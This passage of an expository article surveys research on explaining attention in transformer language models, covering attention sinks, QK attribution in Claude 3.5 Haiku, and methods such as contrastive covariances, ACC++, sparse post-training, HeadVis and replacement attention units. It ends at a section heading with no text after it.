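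The gate on the values cut massive activations by almost nine tenths, but the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention. Qiu and colleagues infer that a sink can exist without massive activations. Gu and colleagues' models with an extra key support this, because their attention gathered on that key without any massive activations forming. In ordinary Llama models, however, the single-coordinate intervention showed that the massive activation does help produce the sink. In the study of hybrid models, which replace some softmax attention layers with a linear kind that takes less compute, sink tokens were less reliably the tokens with the largest activations.

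Peng and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that sinks are a defect and that gating improves models by removing them. They trained models with a billion parameters and compared gating with a method that strengthens the sink by reserving some coordinates of the residual stream for the first position and using the others for the remaining tokens. At one learning rate, the ordinary model had a sink rate of 54 per cent and an average score of 52.3 on six benchmarks. Gating lowered the sink rate to 0.5 per cent, the other method raised it to 71 per cent, and both raised the average score to 54.6. A model can apparently do equally well with almost no sinks or with more than usual, provided its heads have a reliable way to do nothing.

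### What a large weight can mean

By the usual standard for the weight sense of "pull", a sink pulls hardest because it gets more attention than any other token, and gets it from nearly every query. It also passes the stricter test, which requires that a large part of the attention not depend on the query. Yet in GPT-2, erasing the word at the first position leaves the attention to that position unchanged. The test correctly identifies attention that doesn't depend on the query, but that attention need not depend on the word either.

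Some models, including Qwen and Pythia, have no opening marker, so the sink forms on the first word of the text. If a text begins with "Chocolate", many heads will give that word a large weight, and an attention plot could suggest that the model is drawn to chocolate. Putting another word in the same place tests this. If "Gravel" gets about as much attention, the weight comes from the position. A claim that a word pulls the model, in the sense of getting a large weight, needs this comparison. Maiorca and colleagues do a version of it by removing the average effect of position. Models still agree strongly after that, which shows that attention to ordinary words carries information about the text.

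Sinks also distort the weights of all the other tokens. Suppose a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a sink, 5 per cent to one name and 5 per cent to everything else. If the sink disappeared and the other scores stayed the same, the name's share would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. So one can't compare a word's attention weight between two heads, or between a gated model and an ordinary one, without knowing how much attention the sink gets in each.

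## Can a head's choice of token be traced to its causes?

Attention sinks show that a head's choice of token may have little to do with the chosen word. Explaining the choice requires breaking down the score behind the attention weight. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published QK attribution, a method for doing this in terms of recognisable features, and used it to explain several choices by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

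QK attribution addresses a limitation of attribution graphs, an earlier method from Anthropic that traces an output back through the features that contributed to it. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed so that one feature's influence on another is linear. They can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the first token, which is the part of the computation one would most like to understand. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it.

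### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder approximates the residual stream at a position as a sum of features, so the stream x can be written as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b + e

Each f is the direction of a feature, and each a is how active that feature is. The vector b is a constant, and e is the autoencoder's error. The score for two positions is x_qᵀ W x_k, where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the query and the key and W is the head's combined query and key matrix. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

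aᵢ a′ⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the query, and a′ⱼ is the activity of feature j at the key. The term is large if both features are active and the head's weights link them strongly. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and read the labels of the top pairs. A term that pairs the constant b at the query with a feature at the key is the same for every query, so it belongs to the query-independent part of the score.

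The terms add up exactly to the score, but only because they include the error e, which has no label. If the error terms are large, the labelled pairs explain little of the score. With rotary position encoding, W also depends on the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues expect the method can accommodate this, but their examples leave position out.

A ranking of pairs is also of little use unless one knows which heads to look at. For this, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to a link between a feature at one token and a feature at a later token. The loading of a head is

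a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O V v_s) × attention weight

where s is the source feature, t is the target feature, v_s and v_t are their directions, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. A head that gives the source token 90 per cent of its attention still gets a loading of zero if its OV circuit doesn't turn the source feature into anything that resembles the target. Head loadings therefore do for individual features what value-weighted attention patterns do for whole vectors.

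Loadings become hard to compute when the two features are several layers apart, because information can travel through many combinations of heads. In a model with 20 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or skip the layer, so five layers allow 21⁵ routes, or about four million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. However, the links then also run through feed-forward networks, which are not linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

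### How Haiku finds "Sally"

QK attribution gives a reason for each of the two steps of induction. In the first step, heads move information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Their attention scores come mostly from pairs of a "first name" feature at the query and a "title preceding name" feature at the key. The title feature also responds to words like "Mr." These heads resemble previous-token heads because the title comes just before the name, but the features involved are about content. In a text with several titles, these features don't explain which one the heads would choose. Presumably they would choose the nearest, using positional information that the analysis leaves out.

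In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attend back to "Sally" and copy the name. Two kinds of pair raise the score, one for any name and the other for the names of aunts and uncles, which the heads can detect because of the first step.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by reducing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the heads with high loadings, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead, an effect that had to come from a change in where the heads attended. Deleting "Sally" from the prompt would have been a much weaker test, because it would also have removed the name that the heads copy.

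The researchers had to change many heads because other heads compensate. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. So if a researcher disables one head and the output stays the same, that head may still have contributed to the output before it was disabled.

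A single attention score can also have several causes. When the prompt is about "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query pairs with a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the key, and features for names of aunts at the query and key also pair with each other. Either match would raise the score without the other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt", are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification because other pairs also contribute, including the query's constant term with general name features.

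They found a similar mixture when Haiku completed a French prompt meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Reducing the "opposite" features at the query made the model predict "petit" or French words close to it in meaning, such as "faible". Reducing "adjective" features at the key had a similar but smaller effect.

### Correct answers and yellow bananas

Copying a name is an easy case because the reason for attending to it is nearby in the text. Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". At the end of the prompt, certain heads attend to the tokens of option B, and their scores depend on a "correct answer" feature there. Part of the score pairs that feature with the query's constant term, so these heads always favour correct answers. Another part pairs it with features that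 are active when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer, so the heads favour correct answers more strongly in that context.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of option A or C. Haiku's answer changed in ways that supported the mechanism. The heads evidently respond to the feature, whichever year it is attached to. They attend to "1945" because earlier layers have marked it as correct, and they would have no such reason to attend to it after a question about the American Civil War.

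This doesn't explain what made the feature active on "1945". The graph shows contributions from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the end of the war in the question. Beyond that, the inputs from other tokens are lost in the autoencoder's errors, so the trace stops just before the model uses information about history.

The mechanism can't be the only one that models use for multiple choice, either. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the causal mask prevents the options' tokens from receiving information about the question, so no "correct answer" feature could form on the right option unless the model predicted the question.

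In the third case, Haiku checks a statement. It answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. Two sets of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the "concordance heads", the pair of yellow and banana features raises the score and the pair of red and banana features lowers it. In the "discordance heads", these effects are reversed. The concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties, the discordance heads write one for discordant statements, and later layers turn these into "Yes" or "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

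The researchers then suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature at the colour word, changing only the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" required larger changes to the concordance heads, perhaps because a statement must pass several checks to be accepted, but failing one is enough for it to be rejected.

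The same heads are also involved in checking arithmetic. Haiku outputs "Yes" for "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 is changed to a 6. When the sum is correct, the concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number, and the discordance heads attend less. Their attention scores depend on a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. Again, there was no clear sign that the model had computed the sum beforehand.

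The banana case is the best evidence so far that attention can be traced from its causes to its effects, because one intervention changed the features, the attention and the answer together. "Banana" gets attention whether the stated colour is yellow or red, but from different heads, so a plot that averages over heads could look much the same for a "Yes" and a "No". However, the evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues describe their account of the heads as preliminary.

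### Comparing matched and mismatched keys

QK attribution requires trained autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026) avoids them by starting from a property the researcher chooses. For each query, the researcher collects some keys that match it in that property and some that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then multiply each entry of the query by each entry of the key and average the products separately over the matched and mismatched pairs. The difference between the two resulting matrices shows which parts of the query and key respond to the match.

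Suppose queries and keys have only two entries, one for colour and one for shape, and each entry is 1 or −1. The researcher is interested in colour, and the keys in both sets happen to have the same shape as the query.

| Query entry × key entry | Average if colours match | Average if colours differ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour × colour | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Colour × shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape × colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
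| Shape × shape | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shape contributes to the score in both sets, so it cancels and only colour remains. In a real head, a property won't correspond to a single entry, so a standard matrix operation, singular value decomposition, is used to find the directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference. The number of directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the difference's squared size is an estimate of how many dimensions the property takes up.

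The first test of the method used single heads trained on an artificial task where the right answer was known. Each text contained 16 items, each with two hidden properties and a label, and the head had to find the item whose properties matched a given query and report its label. The method recovered the number of dimensions of both properties when the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping the recovered parts of two keys moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the right number.

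The paper examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, corresponded to a single direction in the keys. On 1,000 test prompts, exchanging these parts of the keys moved attention from one category to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, far better than exchanging random parts did. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use features that the method hadn't isolated.

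A second experiment used prompts that place nine items in nine boxes and then ask which box holds, for example, the jam. A head could find the box by order, since the jam was the second item and went in the second box, or by the item's identity. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either the order or the identity information in the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The paper applied the same method to Qwen 3-4B, another open model.

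The query can also be split into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, this splits every token's score in the same way. In the paper's example, identity contributes more than order, and some of each score remains unexplained. The order part also favours a wrong box, which the final attention weights would not show. The split is partly arbitrary, since anything the order and identity parts share counts towards whichever is removed first.

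The two methods have roughly opposite weaknesses. Contrastive covariance can find only what someone thought to test for, so it would not have found the concordance heads, which surprised the researchers who discovered them. QK attribution can find things nobody thought to test for, but its units are single directions, so it would probably split a property with nine or ten dimensions across many pairs of features, and researchers might not recognise those pairs as one property.

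### Why one token got more than another

Both methods explain scores, but a score alone does not determine an attention weight. Suppose the text about Aunt Sally also mentions a garden and a neighbour called Bob. A head's scores at the second "Aunt" might break down as follows.

| | Sally | Bob | garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the aunt-name pair | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From the any-name pair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
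| Score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The any-name pair supplies a quarter of Sally's score, but removing it would only lower Sally's weight to 0.91. Bob's score would drop by the same amount, so Sally would still get 20 times as much attention as Bob. The pair therefore helps explain why the head preferred "Sally" to "garden", but not why it preferred "Sally" to "Bob". Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of the competing tokens, including pairs that lower them, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

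Because tokens compete for a head's attention, a token can even be influential when the head takes almost nothing from it. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the first layer of GPT-2 small. One feature in a head's output is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows an earlier "://". If the text also contains "twitter", the feature is much weaker. The attention score between "com" and "twitter" is higher than between "com" and "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but the value at "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007 against 0.119), so "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

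Friedman and colleagues want to replace lists of examples with explicit rules for when a feature is active. A skip-gram rule requires one token now and another somewhere earlier, such as "then" after "If". An absence rule, like the one for "twitter", requires that something be missing. A counting rule depends on the number of occurrences. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. An explanation based only on texts where a feature is active would easily miss an absence rule. More than a quarter of first-layer features have at least one distracting token, which can draw the head's attention away and make the feature less active, and the share grows in later layers. For first-layer features, each copy of the distracting token added to the start of a text, up to four, lowered the feature's activity further.

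About a hundred skip-gram rules per feature describe most of the features well. These descriptions are precise, but a hundred rules is a lot for one feature of one head, and the fit gets worse in later layers. The test was also rather easy, because the rules had to separate the texts where a feature was most active from random texts where it was inactive. A rule that was too broad could still do well. Friedman and colleagues also assume that whatever makes a head attend to a token is also the information it moves from that token, but a head could attend to the previous token because of its position and move information about its meaning.

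A method called ACC++ deals with competition directly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, divide the residual stream by where its parts came from, such as a particular earlier head or feed-forward network. They also split each head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, using singular value decomposition. Each combination of a source and a direction is a candidate signal. The method then

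1. estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after softmax,
2. removes the signal with the largest contribution and recomputes the weight, and
3. repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain the head's choice of token. The method recomputes the softmax with all the competing tokens, so a signal that raises every score equally is left out of the explanation. Applying the same steps to the heads that sent the signals produces a circuit for the whole prompt, using one run of the model and no autoencoder.

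Franco and colleagues tried this on sentences that name two people and stop just before saying which of them receives something from the other, so the model should supply the recipient's name. In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components with an earlier version of the method to 87 with ACC++. The earlier version approximated softmax linearly and chose signals less precisely, so both changes probably contributed. Many components in the larger circuits were evidently not needed to explain where the heads attended.

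The circuits also show that one head can copy the right name in response to different signals. In GPT-2, an important head in the tenth layer copies the answer. When the answer is the second of the two names, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at "to", and the match makes the copying head attend to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this signal would lead to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, the circuits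 used the same components, but some of the signals were specific to one language.

Researchers can't always put these signals into words. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether a language-model judge accepted the description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. By this modest standard, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma, the largest of the three. The circuits also stop at feed-forward networks. ACC++ can show that such a network wrote a signal that changed a head's attention, but not what caused the network to write it.

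### When many heads share one job

All of these methods explain one head at a time, although the hydra effect suggests that heads don't work separately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into many simple pieces that can extend across all the heads in a layer. Training encourages a division in which only a few pieces matter for any one text. Removing any combination of the others, even the most harmful one, must leave the output unchanged.

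An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. The calculation includes the rotation for position, so Bushnaq and colleagues can see how a pair's strength changes with distance, which the Aunt Sally analysis could not show. One head in the second layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token and would normally be called the previous-token head. But the pair of pieces responsible also operates in most of the layer's other heads. When the researchers removed that pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

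The same query piece, which is active on 96.7 per cent of tokens, also pairs with a key piece that is active on punctuation, newlines and some common words. This pair is strongest at longer distances. Much of the attention to earlier commas and full stops therefore seems to depend on the key and its distance, and very little on the current token. In this way, the weights of a trained model can produce a query-independent preference for punctuation.

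Other researchers train a substitute for the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each layer with units that are easier to interpret individually, and recovers cleaner versions of known patterns such as induction. Neuronpedia's public tool *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* includes these units in its graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Such a graph describes the original model only to the extent that the substitute computes its outputs in the same way as the original.

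Researchers can also change a model until its attention is simple enough to follow. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every connection between a query and a key. An open gate leaves the attention weight unchanged, and a closed gate sets it to exactly zero. They then train the model further, penalizing open gates while requiring it to predict text about as well as before.

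GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its possible connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, each head averages far less than one open connection per query, so a head usually moves nothing.

The retraining also made the circuits smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 61 heads were needed to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter before the retraining, and 9 were needed after it. Across the other tasks and both models, the original circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5 to 97 times as many connections as the circuits after retraining.

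Draye and colleagues also traced how the retrained, sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carry most of the influence from "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. They consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found for the French version, and in both cases a feature for "opposite" helps direct attention to the adjective. But in Haiku that feature acts at the query, while in the sparse GPT-2 it acts at the key, and the query depends mostly on features for bracketed or quoted words.

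A similar difference could exist between the sparse GPT-2 and the original. Retraining lets the model reorganise its connections, so the nine copying heads may have taken over work that the original spread over many more heads. Their circuit shows one way a network of this design can copy letters while predicting text almost as well as the original. Researchers would still have to intervene in the original GPT-2 to find out why it attended to a particular letter.

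## Do these explanations hold on ordinary text?

Kamath and colleagues started from a task, such as a multiple-choice question, and looked for the heads that mattered to the answer. This can show what a head does in that task, but multiple-choice questions are a tiny part of the text a model reads, and the head may mostly do something else. Luger and colleagues started from the head instead, using HeadVis, a tool they released in May 2026. It displays the ordinary texts on which a head attends most strongly, and a researcher can then split any attention score, or any part of the head's output, into features. They studied four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a researcher would infer from a single task.

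### Induction by rhyme

The usual explanation of induction heads holds up best on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues looked for these heads by measuring how much attention each head gives, in ordinary text, to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Early-layer heads with high scores often match identical tokens. Heads in the middle layers match more loosely, linking a word to its translation or its opposite, "aunt" to "uncle", or the first item of one list to the first item of another. The score counts only identical tokens, so it misses most of this looser matching.

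One of these heads matches sounds. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later line ending in "gleam", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam" to copy from. The main contribution to the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Like any induction head, the head then raises the probability of another line break. The usual account of induction heads therefore still works if we replace "same token" with "same feature", and this looser matching happens entirely in the QK circuit.

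### One head with three behaviours

Anthropic's researchers already knew that one early-layer head helps measure the length of a line. At each line break, it attends to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the same head also connects the pieces of years and long words. Haiku's tokeniser splits the years 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and the other three digits, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

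Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. All three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, even though the last two are similar: in both, the head attends to the first piece of something the tokeniser has split. These directions may not be the ones that affect the scores, so the researchers use the clusters only to generate hypotheses. Here the texts were consistent with the clusters, and few examples fell outside the three behaviours.

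Even so, knowing that the head connects the two parts of a year wasn't enough to predict when it would do so. In individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which fits a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each of those years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown any sign of a cut-off, and the researchers offer no reason for it. Even if each attribution was right for its own example, the rule people would naturally infer from them was wrong.

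### The answer-selection head

Researchers also misjudged the head that selects the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but in a different way. The ordinary texts on which it attends most strongly contain no multiple-choice questions. Its attention patterns are hard to interpret, which Luger and colleagues find typical of heads in the middle layers. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud without clusters.

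Several QK attribution examples share a common form, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. A feature at the key marks some content as relevant, and a feature at the query indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copies what is stored at the attended token.

The features differ from one setting to the next, so this could be one general behaviour or many separate ones with the same form. To find out, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave similar results. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple choice. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, so they have similar effects on the head's scores. When the researchers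 did the same with a year feature in the line-length head, the closest features were all about years.

Their best guess is that the answer-selection head only helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text, by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they have checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. If they are right, the head favours content that earlier layers have marked as relevant to the next words. Correct answers are one kind of such content, so Kamath and colleagues' phrase about an "overall inclination" to attend to correct answers is too narrow.

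### The city that doesn't belong

The fourth head, also in the middle layers, attends mostly between the names of places, people and sports teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for, so it doesn't seem to simply link names that belong together. To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote sentences containing one item that didn't fit. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

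A follow-up test used 185 generated sentences, each stating that five cities were all in one country when one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, attention from the country's name was higher to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's vectors suggest how this happens. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With the averages over all countries and all cities subtracted, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with its own cities' keys and 0.01 with other cities' keys. Before the head's matrices act, the residual stream vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head reverses the relation.

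The foreign city therefore seems to get more attention because the other cities' scores fall. If five cities have equal scores, each gets 20 per cent of the attention they share. Lowering four of the scores by 3 gives the fifth city 83 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed. A plot of the attention weights would look as if the foreign city had attracted the head.

On ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others mention only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

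### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

In one of those ordinary texts, the head's attention seemed to make no sense. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 87 per cent of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Someone looking only at the weights might dismiss this as noise or take the "a" for an attention sink.

Luger and colleagues first split the score into pairs of features. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query paired with a Zambia feature at the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast, so the example did include something that didn't belong. But it was unclear why the word "a" should have a Zambia feature.

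The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. The researchers searched for a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", found one in an earlier layer, and examined its OV circuit. It writes the same Zambia features that the later head reads. The whole sequence is therefore:

1. The earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and adds Zambia features to the residual stream at "a".
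2. The later head computes its key for "a" from that stream, so the key reflects the Zambia features.
3. At "Ivory", the later head's query contains an Ivory Coast feature, which gives a high score with this key.

They tested the account by changing the country. The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", and it was 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. It was usually higher with the 51 other African countries, with a median of 0.27.

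This experiment also shows that most of the advantage "a" had at "Ivory" came from the query-dependent part of its score. Because of the causal mask, a later word can't affect the key at an earlier one, so the key at "a" was the same in every version and only the query changed. Yet the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which means its score dropped by about 4.3 points relative to the other scores.

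The case is not settled, because the median of 0.27 is much nearer to the figure for Zambia than to the figure for Ivory Coast. Being a different country therefore accounts for only part of the original weight. In the city sentences, a foreign city's key was merely unrelated to the country's query, while here the pair of features raised the score. The evidence for the first step is also less direct than for the third, because changing the country altered only the query. Removing the Zambia features from "a", or preventing the earlier head from writing them, would test the first step.

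The usual picture of attention is a heatmap, which colours each word by the weight it receives. A heatmap can't show this, because a head in the middle layers matches vectors that already contain information from elsewhere in the text. The later head's heatmap would highlight "a" and give no reason to look at "chikumbuso". The earlier head's heatmap would show the link between the two words, but a researcher would first have to find that head among all the heads in the model, and the heatmap still wouldn't show that the information the head moved was about Zambia.

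The evidence shows only that this head, at "Ivory", gave a high score to the position of "a", partly because of information that another head had put there. It doesn't show that the word "a" attracted the model, because the same phrase in a story about a trip to Norway would have no Zambia feature for the head to respond to. Saying that "chikumbuso" attracted the model would be nearly as misleading, since that word got its attention from a different head at a different position.

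### What prevents a full account

Luger and colleagues want to divide an attention layer into units that each do one thing and together reproduce what the layer does. The line-length head is a good place to start because its three behaviours are easy to tell apart. They propose finding weights for three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that their combined output matches the original head's. A head with several behaviours is in one way easier to deal with than a feed-forward neuron with several meanings, because the head can write different information in different directions, such as years in one and line length in another. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to work out which meaning applies.

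A behaviour could also be spread over several heads, none of which shows it clearly. Researchers call this attention superposition and disagree about how good the evidence for it is. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained substitute units that could combine the attention patterns of several heads, and compared them with units that could each use only one. Two to four times as many single-head units usually had to be active at once to reach the same accuracy, and these units more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A paper by He and colleagues reports that about a quarter of the units they trained were spread over more than one head.

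Yet Luger and colleagues, who set a stricter standard, know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are examined together. One of He and colleagues' units, which predicts "you" where the word has followed the current token before, draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia-160M. But each of those heads performs induction by itself, so the behaviour is spread across both heads without being hard to interpret in either. Units that combine heads perform better, which shows that combining heads is useful for describing a layer, but not that the model has behaviours that meet the stricter standard.

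Some behaviours may be hard to describe even in the right unit, because they involve many dimensions. The simplest QK circuit, of rank 1, multiplies one number from the query position by one number from the key position. If the query's number is positive, the key with the largest number scores highest, and if it is negative, the key with the smallest number does, so only two of the keys can ever score highest. Induction has to match thousands of different words, so a rank-1 circuit can't do it. Two dimensions are enough in principle, because the words can be arranged around a circle, but neighbouring words would then get nearly equal scores. Heads in Llama-3.1-8B have 128 dimensions. Researchers have interpreted features with about two to six dimensions, but Luger and colleagues don't know whether most attention behaviours are that small or whether some need almost all of a head's dimensions.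 They suspect that the answer-selection head's behaviour is one of the high-dimensional ones.

Attention also depends on competition between tokens, which researchers can't see by studying one query and one key at a time. A head could follow the rule "attend to a name if there is one, and otherwise to a pronoun" by giving names higher scores. If the name scores 3 points more than the pronoun, the pronoun gets about 5 per cent of the attention they share. Without the name, the pronoun gets all of that attention. The pronoun's score is the same with or without the name, so splitting it into features would not reveal the rule. Luger and colleagues have studied only single query-key pairs and don't know how often heads use such rules. Franco and colleagues' method can detect some of this competition.

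### Looking for better units than heads

Researchers have tried to avoid some of these problems by replacing heads with a much larger number of simpler units. The three main methods differ most in where their attention patterns come from.

| | Attention-output autoencoder | Multi-token transcoder | Low-rank sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The attention layer's output | The layer's input | The layer's input |
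| Attention patterns | From the original heads, outside the method | A fixed mix of the original heads' patterns for each unit | New queries and keys, shared by groups of units |
| Shows which tokens a unit's information came from | Only with a further calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Can help explain why a token got attention | No | No | Yes, in the substitute |

An attention-output autoencoder represents an attention layer's output at a position as a sum of a few features. It is the easiest of the three to train because it can learn from one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues added these features to attribution graphs, but the features helped less than expected because they were often similar to ones already in the graph or easy to guess from it.

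A multi-token transcoder detects a feature at one token, moves it to another using a weighted mix of attention heads' patterns (such as 70 per cent of one head's and 30 per cent of another's), and writes a result there. Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s or the first line of code that broke a repeated pattern. The weights in the mix show which heads move the information. But the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why a head attended to the 2s.

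In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 attention heads of each layer with low-rank sparse attention, which learns its own queries and keys. Each replacement has about 32,000 units, of which only 128 are active at any token. When the prompt is "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. For Pythia-160M, they used a language model to rate how interpretable the units were, and compared them with attention-output autoencoders in 24 tests. The units did better in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15.

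The queries and keys of these units are as large as the original ones, because accuracy fell when He and colleagues made them smaller. The method therefore simplifies what the units move much more than how they determine where to attend.

All three methods also allow each unit to write in only one direction. This separates the behaviours of a head like the line-length head, but it also splits broad behaviours across several units. He et al. list separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian, although a single description would probably cover them all. Jermyn et al. looked for a natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours by grouping units that use the same mixture of heads, but they found groups of every size, with no gap between small and large. The number of behaviours a head has may therefore depend on how finely one divides them.

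Even a single layer may be the wrong unit to analyze. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers that both contained clear induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. To explain which tokens a head attends to, they were also working on "QK diagonalization", which would learn query features and key features matched so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. An attention score would then be a sum over the matched pairs instead of every possible pair.

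### Anthropic changes its priorities

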